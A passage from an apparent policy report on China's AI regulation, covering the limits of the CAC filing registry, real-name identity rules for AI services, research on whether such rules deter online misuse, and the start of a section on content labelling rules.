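The rejection rate cannot be calculated from the registry, because it lists only successful filings and the CAC publishes no count of applications. The 1,245 completed filings could have come from 1,300 applicants or from 5,000. The public records also don't distinguish a company that gave up after months of retraining its model from one that never applied.

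Model updates are almost as hard to see. Qian points out that the registry records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi released a series of new versions in 2025, but the registry has only three entries for them. DeepSeek's first algorithm filing appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before R1 came out, so it did not describe the finished R1.

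The registry records leave out uses that the Interim Measures do not cover, such as in-house tools, military systems and a Chinese company's app for customers in Brazil. The overseas gap matters for fraud because a tool that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners could help criminals abroad without needing a Chinese filing number.

The largest gap in the registry records is the number of services that should have filed but did not. The records give a rough count of the services that filed as required, but no count of all the services required to file, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

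### Had 45 per cent of models filed?

In the best-known attempt to fill in the missing number, 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent, or roughly 137, had completed filing. The figure is plausible because it falls between the 117 approved models that MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* gave earlier that year and the 188 that Cui reports by August.

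Some of the 305 models, including the 60 academic ones, may not have needed to file, which would make 305 too large a denominator. Among the other developers' 245 models, the share that had filed would be 56 per cent (137 models) if none of the academic models had filed, and 31 per cent (77 models) if all of them had. Even this range assumes that every commercial model on the list had to file, which nobody has established.

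Chinese developers had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). The 439 filings at the time equal 29 per cent of that total. This does not show that compliance had fallen from 45 per cent, because the two counts come from different sources and may define a model differently. For instance, a count of released models may include several versions of one model, while the registry has one entry for the whole family.

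Comparing registry entries with the number of companies gives a far lower figure. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reported 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. The registry then held 1,586 model filings and app registrations, less than 3 per cent of the number of new companies alone. Many of those companies may sell advice, resell other firms' tools or never launch a public service, so this percentage is not a compliance rate either.

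Much of the market may lie outside the registry, judging by one official figure. The law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 newsletter reports that the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign, almost nine times the number of filings and registrations at the time. However, that total covers all non-compliant products, not just unfiled ones.

I would therefore not use the 45 per cent as a compliance rate, even for 2024. It is reasonable evidence that many known models had no filing, but we can't tell from it how many of them broke the law.

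### Paying companies to file

Local governments pay companies to complete filings. Qian found that dozens of cities in five provinces offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

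Those are large sums for a small company. The AI developer MiniMax said it spent about $535,000 renting computing power to train its M1 model, less than the largest reward. An algorithm filing is mostly paperwork, so it surely costs much less than Shenzhen's maximum.

Rewards can inflate the counts. A company may file a product that it would not otherwise have launched, or file separately for functions that could have shared an entry. It may also set up in a district that pays well, which raises the local count but not the national one. Local officials have reason to welcome higher counts because they cite them as a sign of innovation. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total, as an achievement. By late October, Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) put the city's count at 325,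 or about 26 per cent.

Qian suspects that some entries are a response to money rather than technical progress, but she does not estimate how many, so it is unknown how much the rewards inflate the totals. Five provinces account for about 80 per cent of entries in both her data and Trivium's. They can afford the biggest subsidies, but they also have most of the talent and the large technology companies, so they would probably lead without any subsidies. A better test would compare the change in filings after a district raised its reward with the change in similar districts that did not. Model filings are published by province, so a researcher would first have to look up each company's address to find its district.

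Subsidies improve compliance if they persuade companies that were ignoring the rules to file. If they instead attract products that would never have reached the public, the registry grows but the number of unfiled services stays the same.

### What a filing number proves

A registry entry is good evidence that a named company completed a procedure for a named service by a certain date. It does not show that the company labels its output or verifies its users today, because the registry does not include the CAC's checks on those duties.

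A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the service may be exempt, waiting for the next batch, or listed under another company in the same group. Still, an inspector who finds a popular public chatbot with no number has good reason to ask questions. The registry is more useful for checking a single service than for measuring compliance across the country.

To measure compliance, a researcher would need a sample of services chosen without looking at the registry. Because live services must display the model's name and number, the researcher could pick 200 generative AI apps at random from app stores, decide which had to file, and check their numbers against the CAC's lists. If all 200 had to file and 160 had valid numbers, the estimated compliance rate would be 80 per cent, give or take about 6 points. That estimate would probably overstate compliance in the country as a whole, because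 some app stores already reject apps without a number and websites do not go through a store.

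## How real-name rules tie AI use to a person

A filing number identifies the company behind an AI service, but police need a link between an account and a person to find the customer who used the service to fake a video. China's real-name rules are meant to provide that link. Users' real names rarely appear on screen under these rules.

| Form | What other users see | What the service holds |
|---|---|---|
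| Anonymity | No name, or a throwaway one | Nothing meant to identify the person |
| Pseudonymity | A lasting nickname | The nickname and perhaps an email address, with no identity check |
| Back-end real name | A nickname | A verified identity, or a phone number that leads to one |
| Front-end real name | The verified name | The verified identity |

China's identity rules for AI services require users' identities to be verified but not displayed. Public display of real names mostly affects prominent social media accounts. According to the Wikipedia article *Internet real-name system in China*, several large platforms announced in 2023 that they would show the real names of account holders with more than 500,000 followers.

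Back-end identification can help police after a fraud, but it doesn't warn the victim. The man in the Shandong romance fraud saw only a false face, and a verified name in a software company's records would not have told him whom he was dealing with.

### Company officers and users

A company's algorithm filing names its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm, but only the regulator sees these names. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that fails to file risks takedowns and fines, and in extreme cases the responsible individuals face criminal liability.

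These officers are responsible for how the company runs the service. If someone uses it to fake a car crash, the algorithm officer is not a suspect, because users are responsible for what they make. But a manager may be fined if the company never asked who its user was. Under Article 64 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, regulators first order such a company to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can fine the company 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $71,500), fine the staff directly responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and close the service.

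### The duty to identify users

The Cybersecurity Law's identity duty covers internet access, phone lines, domain names, and services such as publishing and messaging. A chatbot that answers one person at a time is not obviously any of these. The Chinese central government's deep synthesis provisions fill the gap, because their definition of synthesis includes question-and-answer text as well as cloned voices and swapped faces. Under Article 9, providers must verify users' real identities by means such as these:

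| Proof | What the provider learns | Who can supply a name |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone number | The number | The phone company |
| Identity card number | The number, and usually the name | The provider |
| Unified social credit code, which identifies a company or other organisation | The organisation | The organisation, if it knows which employee used the account |
| National online identity service | Normally just the result of the check | The state |

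A phone number proves a user's identity only because phone companies identify their own customers. The *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations*, translated by DigiChina, require these companies to record a customer's real identity when they open a line, including one for a mobile data card. An AI provider that asks only for a phone number may therefore never learn the user's name.

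Article 9 is less clear about what happens to people who have not passed a check. It bars providers from offering them "information publication services", which would stop an unverified user from posting in an app's public gallery. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) takes the article to require verification before any use. The article's opening words support that reading, because they require providers to verify "users", and the provisions count anyone who makes content with a service as a user. But in both the English translation and the official Chinese text, the article expressly requires providers to withhold only publication services. A provider that relied on this narrower wording might let an unverified person clone a voice and download the recording, which could be used for fraud without being posted in the app.

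The final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped an explicit real-name requirement that had appeared in the April draft, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), but chatbots still fell under the deep synthesis provisions. The Wikipedia article also mentions a November 2025 announcement that AI companies would have to register users by phone number or national ID, which suggests that officials wanted identity checked at sign-up.

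### The national online identity service

Since July 2025, national rules have governed a service through which people can prove who they are without giving the provider their name. The Ministry of Public Security is in charge of it, and the rules are the *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025). The process has four steps:

1. The user applies to the state platform with an accepted identity document.
2. The platform issues an "internet code" and an "internet certificate", to use the English terms in Wang (2025), in *New measure to ensure online safety*. The code is a string of letters and digits with no readable identity information, and the certificate is the credential that carries it.
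3. When the user signs up for a participating service, the provider asks the state platform to check the certificate.
4. The platform normally returns only the result. The provider may not then demand the user's name or identity number, unless the law requires it or the user agrees.

Accepted documents include mainland identity cards, permits for residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and permanent residence cards for foreigners. The list omits ordinary foreign passports, so a foreign student in Beijing would probably need another way to verify their identity.

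The arrangement gives providers less information about their users while allowing the state to collect more. To answer a request, the state platform has to identify both the person whose certificate it is checking and the service that sent the request. It could therefore build a list of the services where a person has verified an account, which would otherwise be scattered among many companies. It does not need to see what the person types into a chatbot. The rules forbid the platform from using the data for other purposes without the person's separate consent, unless other laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. That exception is probably wide enough to cover criminal investigations.

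On paper, the service is voluntary for both users and providers. Government bodies must keep other ways of proving identity, and platforms must treat people who use them equally. In May 2025, two months before the rules took effect, the service had 6 million activated identities and had carried out 12.5 million checks, according to Xinhua's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025). China had about 100 times as many generative AI users that December, 602 million, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). Most people were evidently managing without the service in May. We cannot tell from these figures whether platforms have since steered users towards it, for instance by making it the quickest option. People who decline the state service must still prove their identity another way wherever the law requires it.

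### What services ask for at sign-up

Users of Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, can identify themselves with a mobile number or with an account at another company that has already passed a real-name check. If they use an outside account, Kimi's check is only as reliable as the other company's. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), people who withhold identity information may lose access to the service or to some of its functions. Users may not register accounts in bulk or lend, rent or transfer them, and they are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts.

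The English terms of DeepSeek (2026) instead let people register with an email address, which is not among the proofs that Article 9 names, or a third-party account. These terms probably address people abroad, since they refer to the minimum age in "your country" and cap damages in US dollars. They suggest that a Chinese company may know much less about its foreign users than about its domestic ones, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek breaks the rules in mainland China.

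Contract terms cannot stop people from trading accounts. The draft cybercrime law of January 2026 (*网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*) would punish attempts to get round the real-name system, according to the Wikipedia article. It would also cover foreign organisations that serve users in mainland China, if they break the law and harm national security, the public interest or people's rights.

### Checking the face as well as the account

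A fraudster with an account in his own name can still copy someone else's face, so some services check whether the person depicted is taking part.

ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and the Doubao chatbot, introduced such a check in February 2026 after a public scare over its new video model, Seedance 2.0. Pan Tianhong, who founded the media outlet MediaStorm, had uploaded a photograph of his face, and the model produced speech almost identical to his voice without a recording of it. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that Jimeng, the app that offers the model in China, stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references. It also reports that Jimeng and Doubao began to require users to record their own face and voice live before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts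 ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* describes the upload restriction more narrowly, as a block on celebrity faces.

APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, documents a later procedure. An actor scans a code, logs in to an account with Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service, and passes a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. The system then compares uploaded material with the verified face. The actor need not repeat the check for a new costume or hairstyle.

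ByteDance's checks go further than the consent prompt that the deep synthesis provisions require, but a person can pass a liveness check without consenting to a particular video. Someone could pay them to scan the code, or trick them into it, without explaining what the video would show.

A likeness check is better than account verification at separating deepfakes from political speech. Account verification makes someone traceable if they ask a chatbot to help write an essay criticising officials, whereas a likeness check does not affect them. But a ban on celebrity faces could still block satire if it extended to politicians.

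### What the records contain and how long they last

Investigators can do little with a verified name unless the provider can connect it to a particular video. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network activity and security incidents for at least six months. The labelling measures set the same minimum for logs on content without a visible label. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to keep logs when they screen for illegal content and when they mark what users generate, but set no retention period of their own.

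None of these rules plainly requires a provider to keep every prompt and output, but some providers collect a good deal anyway. *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024) reports that Doubao widened its data collection in March 2024 to include conversations and search text. Doubao also promised to keep personal information only as long as needed to provide the service. Moonshot AI keeps registration data and records of behaviour after a Kimi user closes an account, as the law requires.

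The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is short for some frauds. The Shandong victim paid his supposed girlfriend over half a year, so a provider that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the records of the early video calls by the time he discovered the fraud.

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to give police and state security agencies technical support in criminal investigations and national security work. The agencies must act in accordance with the law, but the article does not mention a court order. Operators have the same duty whether police are looking for a fraudster or the author of a banned political post.

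### From a fabricated video to a named suspect

In August 2026, the police ministry publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. In one, a man surnamed Xue in Shangqiu, Henan province, used AI tools to make a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) does not explain how police identified him, but the rules would allow this route:

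1. **File to provider.** The video's hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a content number, as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another translation of the labelling measures, require.
2. **Provider to account.** The provider searches its logs for the content number and finds the account that made the video.
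3. **Account to phone number.** The provider looks up the number that the user gave at sign-up.
4. **Phone number to subscriber.** The phone company supplies the name of the person who registered the line.
5. **Subscriber to maker.** Police establish whether the subscriber was really the one using the account, for example by examining his phone.

Police would probably have started with Douyin, which has to verify people who post. They could have traced the post to Xue's Douyin account and phone number without involving the AI provider. In another of the 14 cases, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's official video was AI-generated, so no AI provider could have helped.

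The AI provider's records matter more when one person makes a video and another posts it, or when a clip reaches a victim privately. Even then, police need a file that still has its hidden label. If a victim films a video call with a second phone, the recording will not have the label.

### How one weak link breaks the chain

The chance of reaching the right person by this route is the product of the chances at each step:

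P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The figures below are invented to show how the chain behaves.

| Step | Careless hoaxer | Hoaxer who removes the hidden label | Fraudster with a bought account |
|---|---|---|---|
| File to provider | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Provider to account | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Account to phone number | 95% | 95% | 95% |
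| Phone number to subscriber | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Subscriber to maker | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| **Whole chain** | **77%** | **8%** | **8%** |

Improving the steps that already work barely helps. Even perfect phone company records would raise the chance of finding the fraudster only from 8.1 to 8.6 per cent.

Removing the label and buying an account have the same effect on the total, but they affect an investigation differently. Police have no name if the label is removed, whereas a bought account may give them the name of an innocent person. For instance, tracing an account sold by the Jiaozhou ring could have led police to a victim of identity theft.

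Real investigations also use other leads, such as payments and internet addresses, so police may do considerably better than the table suggests.

### When a user is held responsible

In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against an internet user who had made AI videos about a dead livestreaming host. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had faced pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency had sued over the damage to its own reputation.

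The court held that users must check whether AI-generated content is true before they publish it, China Daily reported in July. The defendant had not labelled the videos as AI-generated or cited sources, and had to apologise and pay compensation. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that people could not use AI generation to escape responsibility for what they publish.

China Daily does not explain how the agency learned whom to sue. A private claimant cannot rely on Article 30, which covers only police and state security agencies, and Article 44 generally bars operators from sharing personal information without consent. The police can therefore use a provider's identity records more easily than the victim of a deepfake can.

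## Whether real-name rules deter misuse: the evidence

Supporters of real-name rules expect people to behave better when their accounts lead back to them. For this to work, four things must be true of someone who is thinking of misusing a service:

- They believe that someone can trace them.
- Tracing usually succeeds.
- Punishment follows.
- They cannot cheaply use another person's identity.

A simple model shows why the last condition matters so much. Suppose a person expects to gain *B* from an offence, would lose *F* if punished, and puts the chance of punishment at *p*. The rule deters that person if *pF* is greater than *B*. Suppose also that an account in someone else's name costs *c* and cuts the chance of punishment to *r*. The offender can choose either route, so the expected loss from offending is the smaller of *pF* and *c* + *rF*.

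The woman in the Shandong romance fraud gained about 130,000 yuan. The other figures here are invented. If she expected an 80 per cent chance of a punishment that she valued at 200,000 yuan, her expected loss of 160,000 yuan would have stopped her. If buying an account for 500 yuan cut that chance to 5 per cent, her expected loss, including the price of the account, would be only 10,500 yuan and the fraud would pay. Someone who just wants to insult a singer is unlikely to spend 500 yuan on it. A trade in accounts can therefore stop a real-name rule from deterring fraud even when the rule still deters insults, and most of the research is about insults.

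### South Korea's five-year trial

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post, though other users still saw only a nickname. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English translation of the 2012 judgment that ended the rule, debate over such a rule began around 2005, after anonymous posters exposed and attacked several people. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Most sites relied on credit agencies, which checked details such as a person's name and resident registration number.

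In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared a large portal's political forum, where people used nicknames, with a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and in the same period a year earlier.

| Posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
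|---|---|---|
| Portal, 2007 (law begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, 2007 (law begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

The portal's share fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same period of 2006. If the share would otherwise have risen as it did in 2006, the law cut it by about 2.2 points. But the newspaper forum's share fell by 1.71 points in 2006 without the law, so other causes can produce changes of this size.

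Most large sites already verified people at sign-up, and existing members didn't have to do anything new. If the law reduced swearing, it probably did so by reminding people they were traceable, because the sites had little more information about them than before.

The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.58 per cent in the six months before the law took effect to 3.26 per cent in the six months after, but the monthly number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351. People were posting more than twice as much, with a presidential election that December.

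Cho and Kim also followed individuals. Of the portal users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32 per cent did so again in the month after it, compared with 30 per cent in 2006. Frequent posters account for much of the fall in the totals, but in the analysis of individuals, they swore more after the law. Some of the fall may have come from people joining or leaving the forum rather than from users changing their habits.

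The Constitutional Court of Korea noted that the regulator's own research found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Poynter (2012), quoting the technology news site TechCrunch, put the decrease in malicious comments at 0.9 per cent.

By April 2012 the government had announced that it would repeal the rule, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared 13,219 political comments posted on 26 sites during a two-week election campaign. Abusive words appeared in 18.1 per cent of comments on the five sites that still verified identities and 11.5 per cent on the other 21.

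Heavy commenters wrote 48 per cent of the comments on the verifying sites but only 21 per cent elsewhere. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote and still found more abuse on the verifying sites. This does not establish that verification makes people ruder, because the sites chose whether to comply and their audiences may have differed in other ways. But the result is hard to reconcile with verification being a strong deterrent.

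People who commented through a social media account, which let readers see their profile, were less abusive than others (10.7 against 17.0 per cent). They chose to be visible, so they may have been politer to begin with. They may also have cared more about what readers thought of them than about a company having their name on record.

### The breach and the court ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole personal details, including names, mobile numbers and email addresses, of about 35 million users of the South Korean sites Nate and Cyworld. The country had about 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reported the next month that the government would drop its real-name rule.

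The rule obliged sites to keep identity records for as long as a post stayed online and for six months afterwards, though many had collected such data before it took effect. A breach can also weaken later identity checks, because criminals can use the stolen details to impersonate people.

The Constitutional Court struck the rule down unanimously in August 2012. It accepted the aims of deterring abuse and helping victims find the people responsible, but held that the rule restricted speech and privacy too much for the benefit it brought. It gave several reasons:

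- Investigators could often find a poster through an internet address. This fails if the poster used another person's computer, but an identity check also fails if the poster used another person's name and number.
- Victims could already have posts removed, seek compensation or ask for a prosecution. The court thought that enforcing those laws properly would deter abuse better than identity checks.
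- Users could move to foreign sites or to social networks, which the rule did not cover.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not post at all on sites that relied on it.
- People who were unsure what the law prohibited would probably stay silent.
- Stored identity data could leak, or officials could use it for other purposes.

YouTube had already shown that a foreign company could easily avoid Korea's identity verification rule. In 2009 it disabled uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net Korea's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), so it did not have to verify them. Users could change their country setting.

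In 2022, however, the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Who went quiet in China

Weibo began enforcing real-name registration on 16 March 2012. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, followed 166,725 accounts with at least 1,000 followers for 99 days before and after that date. Daily posts declined for about a month and then recovered, but the decline was not statistically significant.

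However, 34 per cent of the accounts posted nothing in the second period. Fu and colleagues matched 3,000 of these accounts with 3,000 similar ones that kept posting, and compared what they had written before the rule. The silent accounts had more often mentioned topics such as the annual political meetings, democracy and Wang Lijun, a police chief at the centre of a scandal.

This suggests that the rule silenced some people who wrote about politics, but the evidence is weak, and Fu and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how often accounts normally go quiet, and some users may have opened new accounts. The words typical of the silent accounts also included Valentine's Day, White Day and Women's Day, which all fall in the five weeks before the rule, so the list may partly reflect when people had been active. The day before enforcement began, the party removed the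 politician Bo Xilai from his post, which probably increased censorship.

*The Value of Social Media Anonymity* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later study of investors, offers stronger evidence. It compared message boards about listed companies before and after China extended real-name registration to all internet services in March 2015. The number of posts fell more on the boards that had been busiest in 2014, and negative posts fell more than positive ones. Negative posts had helped to predict poor earnings before the rule, but their predictive power then fell by 78 per cent, while that of positive posts hardly changed.

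The Chinese stock market boomed and crashed in 2015, which may have affected the busiest boards differently. But a general change in mood would not easily explain why only the bad news became less informative. The rule seems to have discouraged people who had accurate bad news to share.

In *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, Tianyu Zhang compared two Chinese stock platforms that introduced verification at different times and reached a more favourable conclusion. Information quality improved on the platform that adopted verification first, mostly because very active users became more careful. The two results could both be right, since a rule that makes people check their facts may also stop them from voicing well-founded suspicions.

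### Showing locations and names

On 28 April 2022, Weibo began showing the province of users in China and the country of users abroad, based on their internet addresses. Officials wanted to discourage misinformation and foreign interference. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, collected comments on 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes, so they captured many comments before censors removed them.

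Overseas users' comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, then returned to the earlier level. Domestic users reacted far more strongly. On posts about a particular province, comments from people elsewhere in China fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, and the share of critical comments dropped.

Yang and Xu attribute this mainly to hostility from other users. Insults about people's home provinces increased sharply, while comments on national and international issues held steady. They also argue that people afraid of the state would have been most careful when commenting on their own province, yet local commenters soon returned. The initial falls, however, do not distinguish between the two explanations. Comments from locals fell by 92 per cent, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, and those from outsiders fell by 93 per cent. The case against fear as the main cause therefore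 depends on the locals' quicker return and the rise in regional insults.

*Unveiling the Impact of Mandatory IP Location Disclosure on Social Media* (2026) examined 193,761 posts about depression from the four months around the introduction of mandatory location display. Posts became fewer, shorter and more negative. The study had no comparison group, and Shanghai was under a strict Covid lockdown at the time, so the location display may not fully explain these changes. Any effect it had on these posts fell on people discussing their mental health, whereas officials had been targeting foreign agitators.

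In late 2023, the platforms began to display the legal names of popular account holders. China Daily reported that Weibo would start with accounts that had more than a million followers and covered fields such as current affairs, finance, law and healthcare, and that it would display names only with consent. But the platforms said they would limit the reach and cut the revenue of accounts that did not comply, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, WeChat, Other Chinese Social Media Platforms Tell Popular Accounts to Use Real Names*.

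A news report reposted on downes.ca describes a pseudonymous book reviewer with two million Weibo followers who planned to leave because of the rule. Her case shows that the rule could drive away lawful writers, but not how many left or whether false posts declined. The rule is also a poor test of deterrence because the platforms already knew who the users it covered were, and it mainly changed what readers and hostile strangers could find out about them.

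### False news and the verification badge

The closest evidence on fabricated content is *Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Pang and Pavlou, 2021), which found that verifying Weibo users' identities made them less likely to post fake news. The effect was much weaker if users received a public badge afterwards.

According to Gizmodo, the researchers started with about 5,000 users whom Weibo had caught posting fake news, then narrowed the sample to about 1,335 with fuller histories. They excluded false stories about government or politics, so their result is less likely than most to reflect political caution. Users who chose to get a verification badge posted more fake news afterwards, perhaps because the badge made them more believable.

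Everyone in the sample had posted fake news at least once, so the study can show whether verification restrains people who have already posted it, but not how many people it deters from ever posting it.

The more encouraging result is the relevant one because an AI company's identity check normally gives the user no public badge. But Wang and colleagues studied people who publish posts under their own accounts, whereas an AI company checks someone who may only be making a video that another person could publish elsewhere. Evidence from social media cannot establish whether checking identity before publication changes what people make.

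### Tracing, punishment and borrowed identities

Tracing works against people who use their own accounts. Gao and colleagues describe Tan Qindong, a doctor who questioned the safety of a medicinal liquor on social media in 2017. The police used his registered identity to find and arrest him in January 2018 on charges of damaging a company's reputation. They held him for more than three months, and the company withdrew its complaint after his wife apologised. Such cases may well persuade other people that the police can find them, but they don't show how often tracing succeeds, because failed searches are rarely reported.

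At the time of Cho and Kim's study, online libel in South Korea carried up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000). Gizmodo reports that spreading disinformation in China can bring seven years in prison. But a long maximum sentence does not deter people much if they expect the police to ignore their case. The police may pay more attention when the victim is a company or government office than when it is an ordinary person.

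The condition most likely to fail for organised crime is that offenders cannot use another person's identity. The Jiaozhou ring's customers, for example, bought accounts registered in stolen names. Gao and colleagues write that platforms match users' faces with their identity photos so that nobody can register under another person's identity. This overstates what the checks can do, because someone other than the verified person may later use the account.

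Wang, Pang and Pavlou suggested in *Cure or Poison?* (2017), an earlier version of their study, that malicious users could "easily cheat" verification with fake identities before posting false news. They offered this as an explanation for their results and did not measure how often it happened, but the explanation is consistent with the Jiaozhou buyers' preference for verified accounts.

A real-name rule may still help by making accounts more expensive. The price will hardly deter a criminal who needs one account for a large fraud, but it might deter a spammer who needs thousands. Platforms can raise the cost further by closing stolen accounts quickly, so that buyers have to keep replacing them.

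### From insults to fraud and deepfakes

Some evidence suggests that traceability makes ordinary people more careful, although its effect on abuse in South Korea was small or doubtful. How far this applies to AI misuse depends on how much the offender could gain and how much planning the offence takes.

A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate may resemble the people in these studies. He may act on impulse, use his own phone and give little thought to hiding his identity. A warning at sign-up that the company knows who he is could deter him. He could also decide that the classmate will never report him, or use a tool that does not ask for his name.

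Traceability does not always stop people who fake disasters for attention either. The man in Shangqiu who posted an AI video of a car crash used Douyin, which has to verify the identity of people who post.

The finding that investors share less bad news under their real names is no evidence that real-name rules would deter fraud gangs, whose behaviour is much less like what the researchers measured. A gang can spread the cost of false identities over many victims, work from abroad and send its videos privately.

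The results on political speech should not count as successes against misuse. A rule that silences critics may even make fraud harder to expose, if people become afraid to warn others about a suspicious company.

### What victims gain and other users pay

Defenders of identity checks can argue that tracing helps victims even when it deters nobody. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may need to identify its maker to stop them and claim compensation, and an arrest can protect the next victim. The idea of identifying users remained popular in South Korea after the court ruling. Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* describes a later debate over a bill to display the user IDs of everyone who posted or commented online. Supporters argued that malicious comments harm ordinary people as well as celebrities, so commenters should take more responsibility.

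This is a good argument for being able to identify offenders, but a real-name rule helps only in cases that police could not solve without it. To use invented figures, if police could identify 60 of 100 offenders from payments, devices and internet addresses, and 75 with verified names as well, the rule would help in 15 cases. It would help in fewer cases for offences in which people commonly use stolen identities.

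Real-name rules burden everyone who uses the service, including people who never misuse it. Users have to trust the company with their identity or with a phone number that can be traced to them, and some will avoid sensitive subjects as a result. People without an accepted identity document cannot use the service. China's national online identity service reduces how much identity data each company needs to hold, but it does not help people who lack the document.

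Keeping less data for a shorter time would limit the damage from a breach, but it would leave less evidence for victims who discover a crime late. Regulators could also reserve the strictest checks for tools that copy faces and voices, where the risk of impersonation is greatest, and let people ask a chatbot about politics or depression without giving their names.

Even then, a fraud victim may need payment records more than sign-up records. In the Shandong case, payment records could lead police to whoever received the money, even if the woman had made the videos with a borrowed account.

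## How visible and hidden labels on AI content work

A label is the only one of China's three controls that someone watching a fake video might notice.

A visible label is a mark that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the corner of a picture. A hidden label is machine-readable information in the file that records its AI origin and provider. The Chinese central government's labelling measures require both. The technical details are in GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). This standard is compulsory, unlike the recommended standard that companies use for filing. Compulsory standards have almost the authority of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes an English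 translation.

### When each label is compulsory

The hidden label is compulsory in almost all cases. Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions requires providers to mark any content that people generate or edit with their services.

The visible label is required only when content might confuse or mislead the public. Article 17 lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces, realistic virtual scenes, and any other service that generates content or significantly alters it. Other synthesis services must let users add a visible label but need not add one themselves. Qian notes in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. A cartoon of a talking cat might need only the hidden label, while a realistic picture of a flooded town would need both.

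### Metadata and watermarks

A hidden label can be metadata or a watermark. Metadata is descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture, like a note on the back of a photograph. A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself, too faint for people to notice but readable by software. If someone copies only the picture, the copy loses the metadata but may keep the watermark.

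China requires the metadata but only encourages the watermark. In a Q&A published with the measures, the CAC said that watermarks, and hidden labels inside the wording of a text, were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, wrote in an article translated by Geopolitechs as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that many small and medium-sized sites could not have handled watermarks.

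Watermarks also hold much less information. The video tool in Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* embeds 32, 40 or 64 bits. Even 64 bits can hold just eight ordinary characters, and a provider's official code alone has 27. Such a watermark can therefore hold a reference number for a fuller record stored elsewhere, but not the record itself. Making an image watermark stronger also reduces picture quality.

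### What the visible label must look or sound like

| Content | Form | Position | Size, length or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
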